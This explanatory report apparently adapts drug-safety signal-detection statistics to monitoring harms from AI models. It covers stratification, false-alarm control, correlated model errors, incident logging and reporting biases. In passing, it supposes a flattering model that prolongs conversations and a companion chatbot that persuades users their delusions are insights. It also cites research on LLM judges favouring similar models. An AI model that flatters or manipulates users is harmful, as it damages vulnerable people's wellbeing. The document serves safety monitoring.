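| Use | Model A: reports | Model A: self-harm | Model B: reports | Model B: self-harm | PRR |
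|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Other uses | 200 | 1 | 800 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 41 | 1,000 | 14 | 2.9 |

The crude PRR is 2.9 and the lower limit of the ROR is 1.6, so the standard rules would flag A, but within each kind of use the ratio is 1. Use is a confounder here because it is linked to both the model and the harm. Collecting more reports makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

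The usual remedy is to split the reports into groups, or strata, compare the models inside each one, and combine the results. The Mantel-Haenszel method does this with a weighted ratio, where $n_i$ is the number of reports in stratum $i$:

$$\text{ROR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i} = \frac{(40 \times 190)/1{,}000 + (1 \times 796)/1{,}000}{(760 \times 10)/1{,}000 + (199 \times 4)/1{,}000} = 1$$

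The Mantel-Haenszel estimate works with small strata and needs only the four counts from each. A stratum with reports about only one of the models adds nothing to either sum in the estimate. If a product has always run on model A, stratifying by individual product therefore discards all its reports. Grouping products by kind, such as companion apps or note writers, keeps them.

Stratifying can also uncover a fault. If model B's self-harm shares were twice as high in both rows, at 10% and 1%, B would have 28 such reports in 1,000 and A would still have 41. B would look safer, with a crude PRR of about 0.7, but its PRR within each kind of use would be 2.

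Drug safety researchers have tried the same approach by calculating a drug's PRR only among drugs from the same area of medicine. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, a pilot study, finds few earlier systematic studies of restricted comparisons, nearly all of them about vaccines. It also notes that such comparisons have missed more true signals.

One reason is that strata get small, and Suling and Pigeot warn that splitting sparse tables makes the results unstable. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* shows how quickly the number of groups grows, with an example in which adjusting a study for sex, six bands of body mass index and three smoking categories takes 36 groups. An AI scheme that stratified by four kinds of use, three types of reporter and three age bands would also have 36.

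Regression can handle more variables at once because it estimates the effect of each instead of splitting the reports by every combination. Suling and Pigeot describe a Bayesian version that researchers applied to the World Health Organization's database of drug reports. It removed some false signals caused by other variables and detected some established problems earlier than the simple tables did. But regression can adjust only for information that the reports contain. If lonelier people choose one companion app over another and the report form doesn't ask about loneliness, no method will remove that difference.

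An analyst can also adjust for too much. If a flattering model keeps people talking for hours, long conversations are partly an effect of the fault, so comparing it with other models only among conversations of the same length would leave some of the harm out of the estimate. Adjusting for kind of use is safer, because people usually choose the product before the model can influence them. Adjusting for conversation length can help explain how a fault works, but that result shouldn't replace the main estimate.

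### Searching many groupings without drowning in false alarms

Pooling multiplies the number of possible tests. One model with 50 applications, 40 harm codes and 10 capabilities has 20,000 combinations. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and there are no real faults, that means about 500 false alarms. In practice there would be fewer, because many applications don't use every capability and many combinations have fewer than three reports.

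Real faults would be hard to find among the false alarms. If 100 of the 20,000 combinations had a real fault and the test caught 80, only about one flag in seven would be genuine. Pooling the applications before testing leaves 400 combinations of harm and capability, and about 10 false alarms. A sensible routine is therefore to test the pooled groups first, then check the 50 applications to find the source of a flagged harm. Severe harms still deserve separate tests in every application.

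Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Suling and Pigeot describe several methods of this kind as alternatives to fixed thresholds. In the best-known procedure, the analyst sorts the tests by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no fault), smallest first, and compares each p-value with a limit that rises down the list. With 20,000 tests and a tolerated share of 10%, the limit is 0.000005 for the smallest p-value and 0.0005 for the hundredth. The analyst finds the last p-value that meets its limit and flags that test and every test above it. A weak signal from a single small application will almost never be flagged.

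The *tree-based scan statistic* searches groups of every size in one test. It needs a tree of codes, such as the ladder from the reporter's words up to a family of capabilities. As *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains, the method cuts the tree at many different points and checks each branch for excess risk, from one diagnosis, such as a paralysed bowel, up to all diseases of the digestive system. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives the formula for adverse event reports. If a branch $G$ holds $c_G$ of the model's $C$ reports and $x_G$ of the database's $X$ reports, its score is

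$$c_G \ln\frac{c_G}{x_G} + (C - c_G)\ln\frac{C - c_G}{X - x_G} - C \ln\frac{C}{X}$$

The published version leaves out the last term, which is the same for every branch. A branch counts only if the model's share of the reports is larger there than in the rest of the tree.

Model M from the earlier example had 800 of the 6,800 reports, including 24 of the 84 about harm H. Suppose H is omission, and the 84 reports divide equally among missing medicines, allergies, dates and contract terms, with 21 in each group, 6 of them M's. Each of these four codes scores 1.8, and the omission branch as a whole scores 7.3. To judge whether 7.3 is unusual, the analyst simulates databases, as in the likelihood ratio tests, and compares 7.3 with the highest score from any branch in each one. This comparison accounts for searching every branch, so the analyst needs no separate correction.

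Analysts have to fix the tree before they look at the counts. They also have to choose one main branch for any report coded with two capabilities. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, notes that the method is as open to confounding as other signal detection methods. In the companion-app example, TreeScan would flag model A for self-harm just as the plain PRR does. Some researchers have therefore combined it with adjustment for patients' characteristics.

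Repeating the tests every month makes false alarms more likely. Suling and Pigeot describe sequential tests, which compare the running count of events with the expected count and set thresholds that allow for repeated testing. In one analysis of vaccine records, such a test detected a rise in a type of bowel obstruction after 2,589 doses of a rotavirus vaccine. The expected count depends on how many people use the product, so reports alone are seldom enough to calculate it.

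A simpler safeguard is to treat the first flag as a candidate and test it again on reports that arrive later. Of 500 chance findings, about 12 would pass a second independent test. Findings caused by confounding would pass every time, so this check does not replace stratifying.

### Do failures really spread across tasks?

All these methods are more useful if applications that share a capability tend to fail together. Nobody appears to have tested this on reports of harm. The closest evidence comes from studies of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

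Some of these studies find that one general factor explains most of the differences between models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds that on four benchmarks the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It was 64% for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. The 64% figure is based on four models, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. Much of the general factor may also reflect newer models being better at nearly everything.

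A common factor in test scores across models is weak evidence for pooling reports across applications. It means that models that do better than others on one test usually do better on other tests too. An omission from a clinic's note and an omission from a lease could still have different causes.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is more useful because it looks at which tasks go together. It identifies eight underlying skills from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Tasks with the same label often fell under different skills. For example, XSum, which involves summarising news, was grouped with tasks that require understanding a long document, while SQuALITY, which scores whether a summary is faithful, was grouped with arithmetic, apparently because both demand exactness. Two question-answering tests were also split, one under graduate-level reasoning and the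 other under long documents.

A monitor who pools everything called "summarising" may therefore be combining different kinds of failure. Choosing what to include in a summary and copying a dose correctly could go wrong for different reasons, which is an argument for recording the type of error as well as the capability. But the number of skills a study finds depends on the tasks and models it includes, and the open models in this study were small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

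The best support for the imagined hospital comes from research on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks. Performance fell as the input grew, even when the model could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed distractions. Shortening the input reduced the loss. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven long-input benchmarks, letting the models read selected parts instead of everything. Opus 4.5 did between 0.4 percentage points worse and 40 points better than when it read the full input, and GPT-5.6 Sol did between 1 and 31 points better.

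These results make it plausible that one trigger causes failures in several tasks and that one fix helps with all of them. But the second study found that its tasks needed little of the information in their long inputs. A discharge summary may need a detail from anywhere in the record, and a model that reads selectively could skip the page that mentions the blood thinner.

### Do different models share the same faults?

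The evidence that different models make the same mistakes is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

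Some of this agreement could come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, controlled for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from other models' answers. Across 38 models and ten groups of benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. They also estimated how differently two models write by measuring how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing their answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike.

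Different models also tend to make similar errors outside general knowledge tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

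Even a partly shared fault shrinks the ratios. Suppose a fault raises M's share of omissions from 1% to 4%. If half of the comparator's reports concern models with the same fault, the comparator's share is 2.5% and the PRR falls from 4 to 1.6. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that a weakness found in one model should prompt checks of related models, since many of them share training data and methods. Finding out which models are related can be difficult. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models.

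The same problem affects schemes that use models to judge or code reports. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Having several models vote does little to prevent this. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

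Most of this research uses questions with a fixed list of answers. A summary can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a four-option question, so models may share fewer errors when they write freely. Still, a scheme shouldn't count a second model as an independent check unless someone has compared the two models' errors.

### What institutions need to record in the same way

Pooling across institutions depends on comparable records of how each one uses the model. MedLog, from *A global log for medical AI*, is the most developed proposal for this. Each record has nine core fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and version, the person or system that called it, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal steps, the outputs, what happened afterwards, and users' feedback. A hospital can add to a record later, for example by attaching a complaint about a summary written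 five weeks earlier.

MedLog's designers tried it in four places.

| Place | What the model did | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicted organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Filled in reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

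The logs showed faults that staff could not see and so would not have reported. In Bern, the predicted risk for patients who were about to deteriorate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last laboratory test increased. The model apparently treated a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors weren't worried, and doctors could have found the low score reassuring.

Only the San Diego system was a language model. It answered 17 questions about each patient's care, often several times. Its repeated answers agreed about 99% of the time when it only had to copy a recorded fact, such as whether the patient had refused treatment, but 86% of the time when it had to work out from free-text notes whether there was an infection. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but the gap suggests that recording which capability was used is useful even within one application, because a single figure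 for the product would have hidden the difference between extraction and interpretation.

The four pilots used different models for different jobs, so they didn't test pooling across institutions. For that, organisations would need to agree on at least these items:

| Item | Why pooling needs it | Is it in MedLog? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | To group applications that run on the same model | Yes |
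| Application or workflow | To detect a fault confined to one product | Yes, as the process that called the model |
| Capability | To group related tasks | No; Kellogg and colleagues would add it |
| Kind of use | To stratify | Not as a core field |
| Length of input | To find a trigger that several tasks share | Can be worked out from the stored input |
| Outcome and feedback | To link a complaint to a particular output | Yes, where available |

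A hospital can start using MedLog on its own, but comparing sites requires record-system suppliers, AI companies and hospitals to agree on shared interfaces. A minimal version for places with few resources keeps only the header, model and outputs. These records would show how much each site uses a model, but wouldn't support most of the checks above.

The Mantel-Haenszel calculation needs only four counts per stratum, so each hospital could compute its own tables and send those counts instead of its records. Very small counts might still identify someone, for example if a rural clinic reports one suicide. The people combining the tables also need to know how each site chose which records to keep. MedLog lets institutions store full details for only a sample of uses or for those that look risky, and a site that keeps mainly risky cases will seem to have a higher error rate than one that keeps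 everything.

Capability codes are harder to agree on than the file format. Kellogg and colleagues' preprint lists discharge instructions as an example of simplifying, but counts them as a summarising job in its imagined hospital. Both classifications are reasonable, because writing instructions for a patient involves both capabilities. But if one hospital files its omissions under simplifying and two others file theirs under summarising, the pool will again be too small to show the pattern. A shared register listing every capability each common task uses would prevent this if all the sites used the same edition.

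## How voluntary reporting distorts the statistics

A reporting odds ratio can be accurate even if most incidents go unreported, as long as the reporting rate for a harm, relative to the rate for other harms, is the same for one model as for its rivals. Voluntary reporting often breaks this condition, which can make the ratio too high or too low.

The table below uses the invented model M again. M has 24 reports of harm H and 776 of other harms, and all other models together have 60 and 5,940 respectively, so the ROR is 3.06. Each row adds one distortion.

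| Distortion | Invented example | ROR without it | ROR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal under-reporting | Three in four people who would have reported stay silent, whatever the model or harm | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| Publicity about H and M | Press coverage prompts 16 of the 24 reports | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| Unequal reporting by group | M's cases of H fall on people who report a third as often | 3.06 | 1.02 |
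| Complaints coordinated against M | Campaigners send 40 extra reports of H about M | 3.06 | 8.2 |
| Complaints coordinated against rivals | Campaigners send 100 extra reports of H about other models | 3.06 | 1.15 |
| Harm to people who never used the system | Half of M's cases of H happen to non-users, who don't report | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| Harm the victim cannot trace | Half of the people reporting H from M name a rival | 3.06 | 1.28 |

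### Under-reporting

Most drug side effects never reach a regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, and its national programme received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, doctors formally reported 2 of the 146 reactions that researchers found on one ward, and a Swedish study of five hospitals found a reporting rate of 14% for serious reactions.

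If under-reporting is the same for every model and harm, it doesn't change the ratio but makes it less certain. With a quarter of the reports, M's table would hold 6 and 194 against 15 and 1,485. The ROR is still 3.06, but the interval widens from 1.90–4.94 to 1.17–7.98. A model with 8 reports of a harm would have only 2, too few for the usual rule.

But if M's users became half as likely to report H and reported other harms as before, the ROR would fall to 1.53 and the rule would no longer flag H for M. This drop in reporting could happen with a companion chatbot that persuades people their delusions are insights.

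### Publicity and lawsuits

Hammad and colleagues list news coverage, social media, regulatory action and legal cases among the influences on drug reporting. Suppose 16 of M's 24 reports exist only because newspapers linked M to H. Without them, the ratio is

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{8 \times 5{,}940}{776 \times 60} = 1.02$$

with an interval from 0.49 to 2.14. All sixteen people may really have been harmed. But people harmed in the same way by other models saw no such coverage, so fewer of them came forward.

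A lawsuit can have the same effect, because it gives people a reason to report one harm from one product. But it might also make a deployer's lawyers reluctant to pass on complaints, which would lower the ratio. Publicity lowers M's ratio for H when it concerns a rival's cases of H, or when it brings in reports of a different harm from M, as the surge of flattery complaints did in the earlier example.

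The simplest remedy is to repeat the test using only the reports on M and the comparator that arrived before the first news story. This leaves fewer reports, and it works only if the scheme was already running by then.

Another approach is to adjust for public attention. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents by including Google searches for "deepfake" in their model, along with a proxy for how widely people used the tools. The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. But more harm from deepfakes also leads to more searches, so the adjustment may remove some of the real increase. There is no official count of deepfake incidents to check the result against.

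### A few people can supply most of the reports

A large American hospital system let its doctors comment on notes drafted by an AI scribe, a tool that listens to an appointment and writes it up. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed the comments from June 2024 to October 2025. The scribe had covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors. Fifty-five of the doctors commented, on 467 appointments (0.93%), and one of them sent 151 comments, nearly a third of the total.

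After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned errors with medicines, such as wrong doses and misspelt drug names. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine, including missing symptoms and a missing phone number for the sleep centre. This second group appears to reflect one sleep specialist who sent a lot of feedback, so its size doesn't show that the scribe is bad at sleep medicine. A specialist in another field may have met just as many errors and corrected them without comment. As Dai and colleagues point out, the silence of the other 415 doctors isn't evidence that their notes were accurate.

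A scheme can check for this by counting each reporter only once per harm. If one clinician sent 12 of M's 24 reports of H, and nobody else in the table sent more than one, 13 reports remain. The ROR falls to 1.66 and its lower limit to 0.91. This check also discards information, because 12 omissions in 12 patients' notes are 12 incidents, and the clinician may be the only person who reads the notes carefully. It is best to publish both results and ask the clinician's colleagues to check a sample of their own notes.

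Larger groups also differ in how quickly they report problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied how quickly residents of New York and Chicago tell the city about hazards such as fallen trees and open hydrants. People in some neighbourhoods report three times as quickly as people in others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents.

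A gap of that size could hide a fault in an AI model. Suppose M's omissions mostly affect Spanish-speaking patients, who report a third as often as others, while other models' omissions affect everyone equally. M then has 8 reports instead of 24, and the ROR is 1.02. Comparing the models only among Spanish-speaking patients would recover the signal, if the form asks about language and these patients under-report every model and harm to the same extent.

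### Coordinated complaints

Anyone can fill in a public form, so a company's critics, competitors or devoted users could organise a reporting campaign. A campaign can change M's ratio without mentioning M. In the table, 100 extra reports about rivals are only about 1.5% of the database, but they are enough to remove the flag from M.

Identical wording, a burst of reports on one day and missing transcripts all suggest coordination, but a sudden surge can also be spontaneous. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,898 posts on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, or about 700 a day, compared with a three-year average of 125 a day. Analysts should therefore tag suspicious reports instead of deleting them, and run the test with and without them. A campaigner may also be describing a real event, so someone should read the reports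 that include a transcript.

### Harms to outsiders, and harms with no visible model

People harmed by a system they never used, such as patients and loan applicants, may not know that a form exists or that they have anything to report.

If outsiders rarely report harms, the effect on the ratio cancels out when all of M's harms fall on them equally, but not when H falls on outsiders and the other harms fall on users. For example, a bank's staff might report that M is slow or confusing, while applicants who are wrongly turned down report nothing. Wrongful refusals would then make up too small a share of M's reports, and the ratio would be too low.

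Other victims don't know which model was involved, and may name ChatGPT because it is the one they have heard of. Drug safety has a related problem called signal leakage, in which a drug appears to cause a reaction that came from another medicine the patient was taking. Hammad and colleagues count it among the main biases in these ratios. For AI, misattribution lowers the ratio for the model actually involved and may raise it for the better-known one. If half of all M's reports were attributed to its rivals, M's ROR would fall only to 2.72, because reports of H and of other harms would move in the same proportion. It falls to 1.28 in the table because only the reports of H move.

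Looking up the model from the product's name fixes many reports that name the wrong model, but it doesn't help a patient who never learns that software wrote her discharge letter. Deployers can reach some people like her by telling them when a model was involved and how to report a problem.

### News records against mandatory ones

California offers a rare chance to compare news-based records with mandatory ones. Every company that tests self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the news.

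If news coverage tracked collisions, months with many collisions would also have many incidents in the database. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. News stories can appear late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

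Fixed rules then placed each month in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two records agreed in 15.3% of months, and Cohen's kappa was 0.062, barely better than chance. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had at least one collision every month. The rules classed the months without incidents as "no evidenced occurrence". Among the other 39 months, the records agreed in about 13. The paper's count of 85 months is puzzling, because the period it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74.

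The comparison gives good reason not to treat a rise or fall in news-based counts as a change in the amount of harm. It is weaker evidence that journalists miss serious crashes, because California's record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The news stories were more informative than the counts. From the stories, the researchers identified when the company Cruise started and stopped operating in California, although they already knew the industry's history.

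The results don't transfer directly to chatbots, and nobody can repeat the comparison for them because there is no mandatory record of ordinary chatbot harms. The news probably tracks these harms no better than it tracks collisions, because harmful conversations are private, whereas collisions happen on public roads and leave damage. However, the study compared counts from month to month, not ratios between models. A ratio could still be informative if journalists neglected the same harms for every model. A scheme that collects first-hand reports also doesn't depend on journalists.

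### Estimating how many incidents people report

Researchers can measure under-reporting by looking for cases themselves and checking how many were reported. For example, if a hospital reviews 500 AI summaries and finds 20 omissions, one of which staff had reported, the estimated reporting rate is 5%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. This method doesn't work for a fault that occurs once in 20,000 summaries, because a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain none.

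Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate reporting rates from the reports alone. A quiet neighbourhood might have few fallen trees or few people who report them, and a simple count can't distinguish the two. Duplicates can. The first report proves that the problem exists, and the rate at which more reports then arrive shows how readily people report it:

$$\text{reporting rate} = \frac{\text{reports after the first}}{\text{total time watched after the first}}$$

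Suppose a city tracks 200 fallen trees for a combined 4,000 days after their first reports and receives 200 more reports about them. That is 0.05 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree waits 20 days on average for its first report. If trees lie there for 30 days, the chance that anyone reports a given tree is $1 - e^{-0.05 \times 30}$, or about 78%.

The observation period has to end at a point that doesn't depend on the reporting rate in a hidden way. If it always ended just before the second report, for example, the estimated reporting rate would always be zero. The researchers ended it when the city inspected the tree, or after a fixed period if that came sooner. They estimated that a hazardous tree goes 2.2 days before its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens.

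The method assumes that reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, so it suits problems that many strangers encounter separately. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private problems, such as food poisoning, where the people who might report are likely to talk to one another. Most chatbot harms are of this kind, because a conversation usually has one witness. If a patient, her daughter and her pharmacist all report the same faulty letter, they have probably discussed it. The method would be better suited to a public chatbot on a city's website that gives everyone the same wrong answer about rubbish collection, though even those reports would no longer be independent if a screenshot went viral.

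### Setting a limit on unequal reporting

When nobody can measure the reporting rates, an analyst can still ask how unequal they would have to be to explain a result. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* uses this approach to find groups of people whom a system harms more than average. Its test asks whether a group's share of the reports exceeds its share of the system's users by more than a chosen factor β. If the group reports at most *b* times as readily as the average person with the same experience, then

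$$\text{true relative risk} \geq \frac{\beta}{b}$$

If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members are at most 25% more likely than average to report a harm, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If its members might be twice as likely to report, that lower bound falls below 1, and the test can't show that the group is harmed more often than average.

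The same reasoning works for an ROR, because the ratio is the product of a part that depends on harm and a part that depends on reporting. If publicity could have made M's users up to twice as likely to report H, the ROR of 3.06 supports a true ratio of at least 1.53. Because the lower limit is 1.90, the signal would still be flagged under any reporting bias smaller than a factor of 1.9. A scheme could print this limit next to each signal so that readers could judge whether a bias that large is likely.

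The published test is also designed for reports that arrive one at a time. One version works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Suppose the test is whether the group sends more than 20% of the reports. With the largest bet the method allows, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the stake doesn't grow on average, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If it sends 40%, the stake reaches 290 after about 56 reports.

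With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the risk of any false alarm, the threshold is 290. The chance that a group's stake ever reaches 290 by luck is at most 1 in 290, however often the analyst looks, so the chance of a false alarm in any of the 29 groups is at most 10%. This avoids the problem with monthly tests, where each new test adds to the risk of a false alarm.

The researchers ran the test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, with β set at 2. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, so the test did not discover the problem.

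A second trial used real mortgage applications and simulated complaints from refused applicants, whose complaint rates varied with their finances. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, and the groups it flagged were 1.65 to 1.7 times as likely as average to be refused a loan despite healthy finances. When the people with the worst finances complained most, the alarm came sooner, but the flagged groups' excess risk of such refusals was slightly smaller. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

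The test requires knowing the group's share of all users. A hospital knows its patients' ages, but an outsider doesn't know how many of ChatGPT's users are teenagers. The test also assumes that the mix of people reporting is stable, so a news story about one group could lead more of its members to report and trigger an alarm without any new harm.

### Three years of Reddit posts

Social media posts are reports of a sort. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people made between December 2022 and November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum created the day after the chatbot's launch. Half of these people posted only once, so the posts did not come mainly from a few enthusiasts, as the scribe's feedback did. But Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated.

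The researchers used software to find recurring themes and tracked each theme's share of the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 covered both, so the two trends were largely separate.

How often people posted about a use of ChatGPT was a poor guide to how common that use was. In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about the new model (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. Yet *How people use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al.), which the study cites, found that such use accounted for only about 1.8% of ChatGPT usage. People post about what surprises or upsets them. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, possibly because using ChatGPT for code had become routine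 or because programmers had moved to other forums. A monitor watching only the posts could have concluded that people had stopped using ChatGPT for code.

To see whether anyone could have noticed the emotional posts earlier, the researchers ran a sequential test that compared each theme's current frequency with its past frequency, which requires no usage data. The test raised an alarm about therapy as early as October 29, 2024, six months before the GPT-4o rollback.

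That date is probably optimistic, since the researchers knew which theme to track. The test never raised an alarm when they used the list of themes that the software had drawn up in March 2023, because the therapy theme in that list described later posts badly. An alarm would have shown only that people were posting more about therapy, not that they were being harmed, so someone would have had to read the posts to find out whether there was a problem. Personal stories about ChatGPT's benefits made up 20% of the therapy posts, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

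### Control harms and plots by date

Two simpler checks need only the scheme's own reports. The first uses a control harm, which is a complaint that the suspected fault could not cause but that the same reporting habits would affect. Slow replies were suggested earlier as a control for unusual reporters, but they are a poor control for publicity about omitted medicines, because a newspaper story about omissions won't prompt anyone to report a slow reply.

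A better control for that story would be omissions in letters that doctors wrote without AI, according to the hospital's logs. If the story makes patients check their letters, reports of these omissions should rise too. If they double while reports of other errors in doctors' letters stay level, about half of the omission reports about the AI tool may come from extra checking. Dividing M's ROR of 3.06 by 2 gives a rough corrected ratio of 1.53. This assumes that the story affected both kinds of letter equally, which is doubtful if it blamed AI.

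An analyst should also plot the reports twice, once by incident date and once by arrival date. Suppose the supplier updates M on June 1 and a newspaper covers omissions on June 20. If the update caused the fault, incidents should start to rise in early June, including some that people reported before the story. If the story only prompted people to report, reports will jump after June 20, but the incidents they describe will be spread over the previous months.

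The two patterns can look alike, because people remember recent events best, so a burst of reports will describe many incidents from the preceding weeks. Plotting reports of the same harm for rival models helps tell the patterns apart, since their users see the same news. A rise in reports about every model on June 21 suggests publicity, while a rise from June 1 in reports about M alone points to the update.

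## Estimating exposure when usage is not published

A plot of incident dates can show that omissions began to rise after an update, but not how often they happen. A hospital deciding whether to keep its note-writing tool needs to know whether the tool omits a medicine from one summary in fifty or one in fifty thousand, and 24 reports are compatible with either rate. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many summaries the tool wrote, which outsiders seldom do, though some questions can be answered without that number.

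| Question | Does the answer depend on exposure? |
|---|---|
| Can this harm happen at all? | No. One verified case settles it. |
| Have at least this many people come to harm? | No. Verified cases give a minimum. |
| Is the harm over-represented in the model's reports? | Usually not, because exposure cancels in the ROR if all the harms arise from the same use. |
| How common is the harm? | Yes. |
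| Is each use becoming more dangerous? | Yes, for both periods. |
| Is the risk acceptable? | Yes, and the analyst also needs the rate for the alternative, such as a doctor writing the letter unaided. |

Accounting for exposure can reverse an apparent trend, as it does for self-driving cars. The US road safety regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

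To calculate a crash rate, the crashes and the miles have to cover the same driving. Abraham and colleagues divided the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by the miles driven in California and got 1.67 per million miles. Police record a similar rate for human drivers nationally, about 2.1 crashes per million miles, but Abraham and colleagues urge caution about the comparison, and it probably shows very little. The database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and some of its incidents happened outside California.

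### Choosing what to count

Cars have an obvious unit, the mile. A chatbot has several possible units, and each suits a different kind of harm.

| Unit | Suits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence | Someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who talks for hours every day |
| Conversations | Harms that happen in one sitting | Some people start a new conversation for each question, and others continue one for months |
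| Messages | Faults in single replies | A fault that takes fifty messages to develop looks rare |
| Tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) | Total workload | A long, harmless essay counts for more than a short, dangerous reply |
| Tasks, such as summaries written | Faults in one capability | Somebody has to define the tasks and label them |
| Opportunities for one harm, such as summaries for patients who take a regular medicine | Rates closest to the actual risk | The count depends on facts about the user that the model's host rarely knows |

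The unit used to measure exposure can change the conclusion. Suppose a companion app has a million users who send 100 million messages a month and receive 500 harmful replies. After an update, the same people send 200 million messages a month and receive 1,000 harmful replies. Harm per user has doubled, but harm per message hasn't changed. If the update kept people talking by flattering them, the per-message rate misses part of the harm.

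Units are also easy to mix up. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second figure counts messages instead of users and includes implicit indicators. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report from a German technology site, misreported the first figure as 0.15% of weekly conversations and multiplied it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. The figure corresponds to 1.2 million people, each of whom may have had one or more such conversations that week.

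The period matters as much as the unit. If the same people made up the 0.15% every week, the share for a whole year would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be 7.8%. The weekly figure doesn't show where in that range the yearly share falls.

### Exposure for one capability

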